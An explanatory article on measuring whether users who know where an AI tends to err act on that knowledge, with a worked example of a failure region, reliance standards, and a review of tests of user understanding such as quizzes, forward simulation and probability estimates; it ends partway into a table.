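# Measuring the gap between what users know about an AI's errors and how they rely on it

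## What it means to understand an AI's errors and to rely on its advice

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends and a person decides. A program marks a suspicious patch on a scan, and the radiologist decides whether to order a biopsy; a navigation app proposes a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. The person makes the final decision because the system is sometimes wrong, and someone who knows roughly when can overrule it. But people do not always use that knowledge when they decide. They can correctly describe where an AI tends to go wrong and still accept its advice in those cases, or reject its advice in cases where they would say it does well. To find the size of this gap, researchers have to measure what users know and what they do, and find a way to compare the two. This is difficult partly because people use words such as "understand", "trust" and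 "rely" almost interchangeably.

### Advice, failure regions and mental models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) breaks a decision made with an AI's advice into a cycle of four steps. A case comes up; the AI suggests an action, which may be wrong; the person decides; and the outcome brings a reward or a loss, depending on what the person did, what the right action was, and factors such as the time spent. The paper's example is a doctor whose software predicts which patients will be back in hospital within thirty days of discharge. She can follow its advice and enrol a patient in an expensive outpatient programme, or she can overrule it. Over the months, she learns from the last step by seeing which predictions came true. Many real decisions lack this feedback. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

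An AI system's mistakes are rarely spread evenly. Suppose a market closes several streets of an old town every Saturday morning, and a navigation app has no record of the closures. The app's routes are good on most trips but often bad in the old town on Saturday mornings. Those trips make up a failure region, which is a describable set of cases on which an AI errs more often than it does elsewhere. A bare list of last month's bad trips would not qualify, because it would not help the driver with the next trip. An AI can still be right in some cases within a failure region. Some routes through the old town will avoid the closed streets, so a driver who ignores the app there every Saturday morning loses some good advice.

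The driver's beliefs about when the app fails are part of her mental model of it. The term is broad in psychology. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), for example, uses it for the knowledge structures with which people describe, explain and predict the world around them. Here it means a user's beliefs about how an AI behaves, mainly about when it is right and wrong. After two bad Saturdays, the driver may conclude that the app always fails in the old town, and then reject good routes there on Tuesdays. Or she may conclude that it fails only on Mill Street, and get stuck on Church Street the following week. Bansal and colleagues call the first belief over-generalised and the second over-fitted. The doctor and her software may also have different information. She may know whether a patient takes his medicines, which the electronic record leaves out, while the software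 has the latest trends in his test results. So she may have to describe its failures using factors that play no part in its calculations.

Even a good mental model of an AI can go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software is right 95% of the time. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a new version that is right 98% of the time but errs on elderly patients. Some of her decisions may get worse, even though the software is more accurate overall, because she still trusts it on those patients.

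### From trust in automation to the error boundary

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) credit Muir (1987) with the idea that trust in an automatic system starts from an accurate mental model, one that lets the operator understand and predict what the system will do. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people go wrong with automation into misuse and disuse. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) equate misuse with what researchers now call over-reliance, and disuse with under-reliance.

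Much recent work still takes its definitions from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that joined this engineering research to the psychology of trust between people. It describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. It also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See traced both failures, in part, to trust that did not match what the automation could do. They added that trust can be more or less specific. An operator may trust a system as a whole or only some of its functions and modes, and may or may not adjust that trust as circumstances change. For example, a driver who trusts the app on the motorway but not in the old town on a Saturday has specific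 trust.

That comes close to knowing a failure region, but it still describes an attitude. Fifteen years later, Bansal and colleagues studied the mistakes themselves, asking "When does the AI err?" They called the answer the error boundary, which specifies for every possible case whether the AI's recommendation is right. A failure region is then an area where wrong recommendations are common. Using a simple game, they showed that people learn some error boundaries more easily than others, especially those that can be stated in few words. The error boundary gave researchers something to check a user's beliefs against. For example, they can test a doctor's belief that her software fails on elderly patients by counting its errors on those patients, whereas it is hard to determine whether she trusts the software too much.

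Later researchers tried to teach users about an AI's errors directly, so that they wouldn't have to learn by trial and error. Mozannar and colleagues (2021) used selected examples to teach people when to defer to a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave users short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular subgroups of cases.

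### Understanding, trust and reliance

Knowing how a system works is different from knowing when it fails. Lee and See distinguish information about process, or how the automation operates, from information about performance, or what it does and how reliably. Almost no one who uses a pocket calculator could explain its circuits, but users know what it is good for. As *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) points out, they rely on it without hesitation, although its abilities are very unlike a human's. The reverse is also common. An engineer may be able to explain how a language model produces text one word-piece at a time and have no idea which of ten questions it will get wrong. Knowing how a system works can help, since people infer performance from process and process from performance, as Lee and See observe. But these inferences can be wrong,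 and a person deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know when it fails.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or mechanical, will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. Reliance is the behaviour, meaning what a user does with the advice. Other factors can intervene at every step. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that someone may have to rely on a system they trust little. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or see what it can do.

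How closely people's stated trust in an AI matches their reliance on it is partly an empirical question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation, 0.425, between people's stated willingness to depend on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. Stated willingness accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, so a trust questionnaire used to measure reliance misses most of that variation.

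A user can also check the advice before acting on it. For this reason, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on tools such as customer-service chatbots, distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance. A customer may suspect that the chatbot has the refund policy wrong and still act on its answer, perhaps because looking the policy up is a nuisance. Another may reject the answer without having found any particular error in it. Nearly all the studies reviewed measured reliance, while few measured scepticism directly. So when an experiment changes how often people follow an AI, it is often unclear whether their opinion of the advice changed too.

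### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is relying on an AI more than one should, and under-reliance is relying on it less than one should. These definitions depend on what "should" means, and researchers do not agree on that. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found three standards in use. The simplest counts following wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. Another applies to cases where the person answered first and the AI then disagreed, and is based on whether the person accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. The third, which only two of the experiments used, is based on whether the AI's influence left the person better or worse off.

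Different standards can classify the same behaviour differently. If a user picks a wrong answer, the AI recommends the same wrong answer, and the user keeps it, the simplest standard counts this as over-reliance. The standard concerned with disagreement does not count it at all, since the advice changed nothing. If the user instead starts out wrong and adopts correct advice, most people would call that a success, and the simplest standard treats it as appropriate reliance, but the scheme concerned with the AI's influence labels it "beneficial over-reliance". A reported rise or fall in over-reliance therefore means little unless the standard is stated.

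All three standards also judge reliance against the correct answer, which the user did not have. Suppose a visitor has to drive across the old town for the first time on a Saturday morning, and knows the app is unreliable there. If her own guesses would be worse, following the app is still her best policy, even though it will sometimes send her into a street blocked by market stalls. A resident who also knows the app is unreliable there, but knows the back streets, should ignore it. So whether users should reject advice where the AI often fails depends on how good their own judgement is there. For some purposes, a fairer standard is an informed benchmark: the best result available to a user who knows how often she and the AI are each right in each region, but not which individual answers are wrong. By this benchmark, the visitor does not over-rely, although some of the advice she follows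 is bad.

### Stated and revealed understanding

Stated understanding is what a person can say or predict about an AI's errors. The driver may correctly say that the app goes wrong in the old town on Saturdays, or correctly predict that it will choose a bad route for a planned trip. A comprehension test is any measure of stated understanding taken separately from the person's decisions. Revealed understanding is what a person's choices imply that she believes. If the driver follows the app through the old town every Saturday just as she follows it everywhere else, she chooses as if she thought it equally good everywhere. Economists similarly distinguish the preferences that people report from those that their purchases imply.

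Neither choices nor quiz answers directly show what a person believes. Inferring beliefs from choices requires assumptions about what the person wants and what else she could have done. A driver may doubt an app's advice and still follow it because she is in no hurry or thinks her own guess would be worse. A correct quiz answer may show only that she remembers a sentence from the manual. She can recite the rule about Saturdays and still fail to notice, when she chooses, that today is Saturday.

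In one of the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), some students rated an AI assistant as unreliable but often followed its advice. Students discussed reasoning questions with the assistant, each with two possible answers. For some of them, the assistant argued for the wrong answer on four questions in a row, and they learned after each conversation that it was wrong. These students rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, but on the fifth question, where it always disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 61% of the time. With only two options, believing that the assistant was usually wrong would be a reason for students to keep their own answer. However, the fifth question was one on which the student had felt least sure, so they had little reason to keep their answer apart from the assistant's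 bad record. The students also gave their ratings in a survey after the fifth question, so the ratings may reflect what happened there. Still, it is hard to read the ratings and the choices as expressions of one belief.

The difference matters in practice because most attempts to help people cope with an AI's errors target what they can say about those errors. A warning, a training course or a user guide can teach every user to answer every quiz question correctly without changing their decisions.

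Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for deliberately ambiguous cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. They changed about 15% of diagnoses without a warning and about 16% with one. The students were already so reluctant to take the advice that a warning could do little to make them warier, so the result is weaker evidence about users who follow an AI readily. Training in AI literacy may also fall short. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme, but those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors still scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions did not. The training was not enough to prevent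 this, though the trial cannot show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

Blanchard and colleagues reach a similar view of general warnings, which had the weakest and most mixed effects of the kinds of help they reviewed. They consider descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail more promising. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people catch the AI's errors and rely on it more appropriately in three domains, although Blanchard and colleagues still consider the evidence limited.

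## Choosing a task in which knowing the AI's errors should change decisions

Like the visitor driving through the old town, someone can know where an AI fails and still be right to rely on it in those cases. A study of the gap between knowledge and reliance therefore needs a task in which knowing the AI's errors should change what people do.

The task has to meet four conditions: users can tell from each case whether it lies in the failure region, users working alone do better than the AI inside that region, they do worse than the AI outside it, and they gain something, in money or otherwise, from right answers. If any condition fails, users who know the failure region may have no reason to decide differently from users who don't.

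### A worked example

A task might have 100 yes/no questions, 20 of them on sport. The AI gets 50% of the sport questions right, the same as guessing, and 90% of the others. The user, working alone, gets 70% right in both groups. Within each group, the AI's errors are independent of the user's.

With only two possible answers, the user and the AI disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. Outside sport, the AI alone is right on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of questions, and the user alone is right on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. They therefore disagree on 34% of these questions, and the AI is right in 27/34, or 79%, of the disagreements. On sport, the AI alone is right on 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of questions and the user alone on 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%, so the AI is right in 15/50, or 30%, of the disagreements. The expected numbers of questions are:

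| | Outside sport (80 questions) | Sport (20 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50.4 | 7 |
| Only the AI right | 21.6 | 3 |
| Only the user right | 5.6 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 2.4 | 3 |

If the AI is right with probability *a* and the user with probability *u*, the AI's chance of being right when they disagree is *a*(1 − *u*) / [*a*(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *a*)]. This is more than one half exactly when *a* is greater than *u*.

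A user who knows these rates should switch to the AI's answer whenever they disagree outside sport, and keep her own answers on sport. She can then expect 72 right answers outside sport and 14 on sport, for a score of 86, which is the informed benchmark for this task. The AI alone scores 82 (72 + 10), and the user alone scores 70 (56 + 14).

The 79% and 30% figures depend on assuming independence, but the 86 does not. Someone who always switches gets the AI's accuracy, and someone who never switches keeps her own, however much her errors overlap with the AI's.

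A user who knew who was right in each disagreement would score about 95, but knowing the regions is not enough to reach that score. Real people can score above 86, though, because they often know which of their own answers are guesses. Suppose the user is certain, and right, on 40% of questions and guesses on the rest, which again gives her 70% overall. If she takes the AI's answer only when she would otherwise guess on a question outside sport, she scores about 89.

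The gain from knowing the regions alone is fairly small. It comes from the 10 sport questions on which the user and the AI disagree. She gets 7 of them right if she keeps her own answers and 3 if she follows the AI, as she would by following it everywhere. The difference is 4 points in 100, or just over one question in a test of 30. Even if users ignored everything they knew about sport, a researcher who looked only at total scores could easily miss the loss.

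### Failure regions that users can recognise

Sport is a convenient region because most people can easily recognize a sport question. In the game that Bansal and colleagues used to study error boundaries, online marketplace workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The right answers followed a randomly generated rule that the workers were not meant to learn, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing if they pressed a button to do without Marvin. In one version, Marvin failed on all small circles. One worker first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and only then worked out that colour did not matter.

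Workers earned less when the rule for Marvin's failures had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles", than when it had one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on others, workers still improved with practice. But when it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, they barely improved, and only about half chose the better action. The researchers hired 25 workers for each version and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless ones, so the results may make learning look easier than it was.

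The payments may also have contributed to the poor result in the noisiest version. Accepting wrong advice cost four times what accepting correct advice earned, so workers gained from accepting Marvin's advice only if it was right more than 80% of the time. With errors on 15% of the objects outside the region, accepting there earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents if there had been no errors. The workers therefore had less to gain from learning the pattern, which was also harder to learn. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

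The sport region is harder to learn than any of Marvin's, because the AI gets 50% of questions wrong inside it and 10% wrong outside. Users would probably not discover it from feedback on 100 questions, so a researcher would have to tell them about it or train them.

People can also carry their beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to another, even when the tasks look quite different. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a fixed accuracy for each task. Participants who finished one task believing the AI 10 points more accurate started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula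 for updating beliefs on evidence, prescribes. Their reliance depended mainly on these estimates. So someone who over-relied on the AI in its weakest task may have overestimated its accuracy there, rather than failed to act on what they knew.

People who are told about a region may still not recognise it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught 20 people descriptions of where the language model GPT-3.5-turbo did well and badly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Participants became better overall at anticipating its failures, but on questions about machine learning their accuracy fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because they matched the questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. In the sport example, a user who recognises only half of the sport questions can score at most 84, even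 if she acts perfectly on that half.

### Users who can beat the AI and have a reason to try

Three experiments in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* show how much depends on the user's own skill. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves. Each participant judged 30 cases, and the AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 in one failure region and 1 of 5 in another. For each case in a failure region, some participants also saw a note giving the AI's accuracy on that kind of case.

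The bird task came closest to meeting the conditions. Participants working alone could tell two kinds of woodpecker apart, but they did worse when they saw the AI's answers, which were usually wrong. Those who also saw the notes did significantly better than those who saw only the AI's answers. On satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, so they could spot many of the AI's errors without help, and the notes made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. A user who is better than the AI on every kind of case can ignore it, whatever she knows about its errors.

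In the remaining task, participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and those working alone were right only 56% of the time. The notes did not make participants significantly more accurate in either failure region, but with about 25 people in each group and five reviews from each region, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The researchers suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But a review could only be genuine or fake, so if the notes showed that the AI was right 20% of the time, participants could be right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite answer, without any skill at judging reviews. To prevent this in the sport example, the AI is right exactly half the time on sport. Reversing its answers does not help, so the user has to rely on her own 70% accuracy.

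Cabrera and colleagues paid a flat fee of $2. They argued that a bonus was unnecessary because their unaided participants did about as well on the reviews as people in an earlier study that paid one (56% compared with 51%). But effort may make little difference on a task where most people are close to guessing, so this is weak evidence that a bonus is unnecessary for the bird task, where care could help.

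*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* describes a stricter arrangement, in which 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid small sums of money for the chance to use it. A computer drew a random price for each task. Participants who bid at least that much paid the drawn price and earned 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram. Because the bid decided only whether they bought, they had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of errors in the ten demonstrations rose from one to three to five. A risk-neutral bidder who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstrations would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell less steeply than the demonstrations alone would justify. However, participants had to write their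 own instructions for the tool and may have doubted those as well.

The informed decision also depends on the payments. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, users should follow the AI wherever it is more accurate than they are. With Marvin's payments, they should follow it only where it is right more than 80% of the time.

### Building a failure region or finding one in a real model

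The easiest way to meet all the conditions is to build an AI that fails on chosen topics. The researcher then knows exactly which topics the AI fails on and can ensure that every participant sees the same number of errors. The 2021 teaching study by Mozannar and colleagues used a simulated AI, so participants' descriptions of its failure regions could be checked against the true ones.

An AI built for an experiment can be unrealistic in ways that affect how people treat it. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that their AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the cases participants saw, because a third of those cases came from failure regions. This mix can itself distort the measured gap. Real systems also rarely fail as neatly as Marvin did on small circles.

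Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, looked for regions in real models instead. They recorded how people answered on their own and when people chose to use the AI. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which people would have done better by choosing differently whether to use the AI. A language model described each group in words, and the algorithm refined the description by finding cases that the description wrongly included or left out. One description was of clear, uncongested highways at night.

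The researchers then taught these rules to new participants. In each lesson, a participant answered an example, learned whether she and the AI had been right, and then saw the description of the region, the accuracy of people and of the AI there, and more examples. At the end, she repeated the lessons whose examples she had got wrong. The researchers tried this on two tasks: spotting traffic lights in blurred road images, with about 50 participants in each group, and answering MMLU questions with advice from GPT-3.5-turbo. The percentages of correct answers were:

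| | Traffic lights | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |

On the traffic images, the person and the AI were about equally accurate overall, so each could be more accurate on some kinds of image. The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). Participants also used the AI's answer more often after the lessons, on 25.5% of images instead of 16.5%. The lessons may therefore have helped partly by showing people where to follow the AI.

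On MMLU, the AI was 20 points better than the person, and the lessons added nothing. A person who is right 53% of the time gains from overruling the AI only where the AI's accuracy falls below 53%. Mozannar and colleagues attribute the result to this gap and to the explanations shown with the AI's answers, some of which admitted that the model was unsure and so could warn users without any lessons. The result may also have other causes. Everyone who worked with the AI, even without lessons, first saw a card with its overall accuracy and its accuracy on some kinds of case, and the paper mentions a performance bonus only for the traffic task. The MMLU result is therefore poor evidence that people ignore what they know about an AI's errors, since that knowledge may have been of little use to them.

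Stringham and colleagues asked whether GPT-3.5-turbo had any failure regions worth teaching on MMLU. For each group of cases, they measured coverage, which is the group's share of all the AI's errors, and the error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. In the sport example, 10 of the AI's 18 errors are on sport, and it gets 10 sport cases right, so sport has a coverage of 56% and an error ratio of 1. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the AI was wrong on at least one case in three. All five mathematics subjects in MMLU met this standard, as did two health subjects, which together contained 36.7% of the errors in the health questions.

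By this standard, MMLU did contain failure regions. But the error ratio doesn't account for the user's own accuracy. At a ratio of 0.5, the AI is right two-thirds of the time, so a person who is right 53% of the time on her own should still follow it. Teaching her to avoid the AI there would lower her score, and if she ignored the lesson, a researcher could easily mistake her good decision for over-reliance.

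A failure region found in one model may not exist in another. On 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill they required, GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, and GPT-4o had only one. Software-generated descriptions of these regions can also be inaccurate. Stringham and colleagues tested how well several methods recovered known failure groups, scoring the matches from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). The method of Mozannar and colleagues averaged at most 3.25, while giving a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common often came close to 4. If a description is wrong, a user who follows it may seem to be ignoring the AI's real failure region. A researcher using a real model therefore needs to check each description against fresh cases, and measure how well users do without the AI inside the region, before testing whether they act on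 what they know.

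## Testing whether users know when the AI fails

Tests of what users know about an AI's errors range from ticking a box beside "I understand how this AI works" to estimating the probability that the AI will answer a tennis question correctly. People who know nothing about the errors can often pass the easier tests. Someone who passes by luck and then relies on the AI where it fails seems to be ignoring what she knows, so these tests can create a false gap between knowledge and reliance.

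### Rating one's own understanding

The quickest test is to ask users how well they understand the AI. They rate their agreement with a few statements, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, and the researcher averages the answers.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, compared such ratings with what people could do. Their 200 participants predicted whether a simulated AI would label line graphs A or B. The AI chose A if a particular stretch of the line contained a peak and B if it contained a valley. The rest of the line also rose and fell, so participants needed coloured highlighting to find the right stretch. For one group, the highlighting covered exactly that stretch. For three other groups, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Everyone practised on 20 graphs, seeing the AI's label after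 each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

With the least accurate highlighting, participants predicted 52.5% of the AI's labels correctly, barely above chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With perfect highlighting, they predicted 69% correctly, and 59% agreed. Across all the groups, the five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with correct predictions (0.24 at most), so they were a poor measure of whether people could predict the AI.

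Self-ratings can also cover the wrong subject. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) had 50 computing students rate their AI literacy on four items: the basic principles of AI, when to use it for programming, its risks and biases, and how to prompt it. The students then worked through 14 Python problems with an assistant that gave bad advice on six of them. Their AI literacy ratings did not correlate significantly with how much bad advice they followed or how much good advice they rejected. With 50 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weak link. But none of the four items covered when this assistant would fail. The students' ratings of their programming knowledge correlated at 0.37 with following good advice and rejecting bad advice, perhaps because spotting a faulty program takes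 knowledge of Python rather than knowledge of AI.

### Recalling what was taught

Researchers who have taught users about an AI's errors can check whether the users remember the lesson, typically with a few true/false or multiple-choice questions and a pass mark. To test whether users know when the AI fails, the questions have to be about its errors ("The AI gets about half of sport questions right") rather than how it works ("The AI learned from text on the internet").

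Short quizzes are also easy to pass by guessing. Someone who guesses on four true/false questions has a 5 in 16 chance (31%) of getting at least three right. Suppose that is the pass mark, and 60 of 100 users remember the lesson while the other 40 guess. About 72 will pass, and about 12 of them, or one in six, will have guessed. If these 12 follow the AI on sport, they will seem to be ignoring what they learned. Requiring all four answers to be right cuts a guesser's chance of passing to 6%. Keeping the pass mark at three but offering four options per question cuts it to 5%.

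A user may also remember a figure and not believe it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over or under 21, with advice from an AI. They told half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time. After 160 photographs, these participants estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among those who had not been told. The informed participants may have forgotten the figure, or remembered it but thought the AI was less accurate on the photographs they saw. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to ask users both what they were told and what they believe.

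The figure users are taught may also differ from the one they need. In every round, Kovach and colleagues reminded the informed participants that the AI correctly classified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. But a user deciding whether to follow the AI's advice needs to know how often that advice is right. The photographs showed equal numbers of people over and under 21, though the researchers did not tell participants so. With that mix, the AI was right 73% of the time when it answered "over" and 80% of the time when it answered "under". The informed participants estimated 71% and 62%, so they trusted the less reliable answer more. The uninformed participants made the same mistake, so the reminders neither caused nor corrected it. Someone who had memorised both reminders would pass a recall quiz and could still misjudge which answer was more reliable.

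The same can happen with a failure region. In the running example, 10 of the AI's 18 errors are on sport. A user who remembers that most errors are on sport still doesn't know whether the AI gets half the sport questions wrong or one in ten.

### Describing the errors in one's own words

An open question such as "When does this AI tend to be wrong?" gives users no options to guess from, but the researcher has to decide which answers count as right. Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used. Two people independently sorted the 200 answers into correct, incorrect and no pattern. They agreed on 86.5% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.745, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and settled the remaining 27 by discussion. Only 37 participants had named the right pattern.

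Coding a user's description of a failure region as correct or incorrect loses useful information. A better method is to apply the description to the questions and count how many it misses inside the region and how many it picks out outside it. Suppose the failure region is the 20 questions about sport, 8 of which are about football. A user who writes that the AI is bad at football picks out 8 questions, all in the region, but misses the other 12. Another user writes that it is bad at sport and films, and 10 questions are about films. His description covers the whole region, but a third of the 30 questions it picks out lie outside. Bansal and colleagues would call her belief over-fitted and his over-generalised, and the two counts show by how much.

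Language models can do some of the coding. Stringham and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to score the descriptions in their comparison of methods, and its scores agreed well with a human judge's (a weighted kappa of 0.84). But software wrote those descriptions, and users' answers are likely to be shorter and vaguer.

Written answers can understate what people know. In the group that Baer and colleagues gave perfect highlighting, 23 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, but only 12 named the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported none. Some of these 11 may have learned to read the highlighted shapes without being able to put the rule into words. Written answers can also overstate what people know, because a coder may accept a passing mention of "peaks" from someone who understood little.

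### Predicting what the AI will answer

Forward simulation avoids the problem of wording. The user sees a case and predicts the AI's answer. The score is the share of cases *x* in which the user's prediction *g*(*x*) equals the AI's answer *f*(*x*). *Rules or Weights?* (2026) traces the method to Doshi-Velez and Kim.

A related test, counterfactual simulation, has two versions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes one in which the user sees a case and the AI's answer to it, then predicts the answer to an altered case. In *Rules or Weights?*, the user instead changes one feature of the case to make the AI answer differently. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the first version to compare how well people predict a language model's follow-up answers with and without the model's explanations of its own answers. A difference near zero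 can be hard to interpret, because people may already have predicted well without the explanations.

On questions that have right answers, people can score well at forward simulation without knowing anything about the AI. Suppose the user in the running example assumes the AI will give the same answer she does. Her prediction is correct whenever they are both right or both wrong, which happens on about 63 of the 100 questions. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, and it reflects only her general knowledge. Researchers therefore need to compare predictions with this baseline or choose a task in which users' own knowledge cannot help, as Baer and colleagues did with abstract graphs.

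Scoring also becomes difficult when there are many possible answers. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, had 86 people watch an AI play a game like noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares and predict its next move at four points. At those points, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people predicted correctly. Because almost everyone got three of the predictions wrong and the other one right, the researchers could find no significant differences between groups who had seen different explanations.

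They therefore gave partial credit. The AI assigned a value to every square, so they could measure how far the predicted square fell below the AI's choice, either in value or in rank. In one version, they gave an A for predicting one of the AI's top four squares, a B for one of the next four, and so on. But with partial credit, almost everyone did well on the second and third predictions, which almost everyone had failed before. Only the first prediction produced a useful spread of grades, and it yielded the study's only significant result. Partial credit helps only when a wrong prediction can be close to the right one, which is impossible with yes/no questions.

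The larger problem is that forward simulation tests whether users can predict the AI's answer, not whether they can predict if that answer is right. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the simulated AI never made a mistake, so even a perfect score was no evidence that users knew about its errors. Someone may be sure that a navigation app will send her down Mill Street without knowing that the street is closed for a market. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) also found that results from such tests did not predict how well people made decisions with an AI.

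### Predicting whether the AI will be right

A more direct test is to show users new cases and ask them whether the AI will get each one right. Stringham and colleagues proposed this kind of test as a better measure of teaching than the accuracy of people working with the AI, because a user may know that the AI is probably wrong but be unable to answer the question herself. Before and after the lessons described earlier, their 20 participants looked at the same 20 questions and said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. Eighteen participants anticipated the AI's failures better after the lessons, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

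The researchers included five questions that fitted none of the failure patterns they taught, to check whether users would apply the lessons too widely. Accuracy on these rose from zero to 63%, but accuracy on questions about moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%. No comparison group answered the questions twice without lessons, so seeing them again may explain part of the overall improvement. Asking "Will the AI get this right?" would also test users' knowledge of the AI more cleanly than asking whether they would use it, which depends partly on their own ability.

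People can also misunderstand the test. In a pilot with six online workers, Stringham and colleagues found nonsensical answers, and some workers assumed they could consult other sources. After rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses, so they recruited doctoral students and friends for the study itself.

Even clear questions can fail to detect knowledge of a failure region. In the running example, a user who answers "right" to every question scores 82%, the AI's overall accuracy. Another user knows the AI is unreliable on sport and predicts an error on every sport question. She is correct on 72 questions outside sport and on 10 of the 20 sport questions, so she also scores 82%. Because the AI is right on half of the sport questions, no way of answering "right" or "wrong" to them does better than chance. Predicting errors throughout a region raises the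 score only if the AI is wrong on more than half of the region's cases.

Scoring the AI's errors separately from its correct answers shows how the users differ. The user who always says "right" anticipates none of the 18 errors. The user who knows about sport anticipates 10 of them, but also wrongly predicts an error on 10 of the 82 questions that the AI gets right. The two scores don't show whether she thinks the AI is slightly weak on sport or hopeless at it.

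### Stating probabilities by topic

Asking users for probabilities reveals that difference. They say how likely the AI is to be right on a question, or how often it is right on a topic. Researchers often score the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A user who says 82% for every question is off by 0.18 when the AI is right and 0.82 when it is wrong, so the expected score is 0.82 × 0.18² + 0.18 × 0.82² = 0.148. A user who correctly says 90% outside sport and 50% on sport has an expected score of 0.09 on the 80 other questions and 0.25 on the 20 sport questions, an average of 0.122.

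| What the user believes about the AI | Right/wrong predictions correct | Errors anticipated | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
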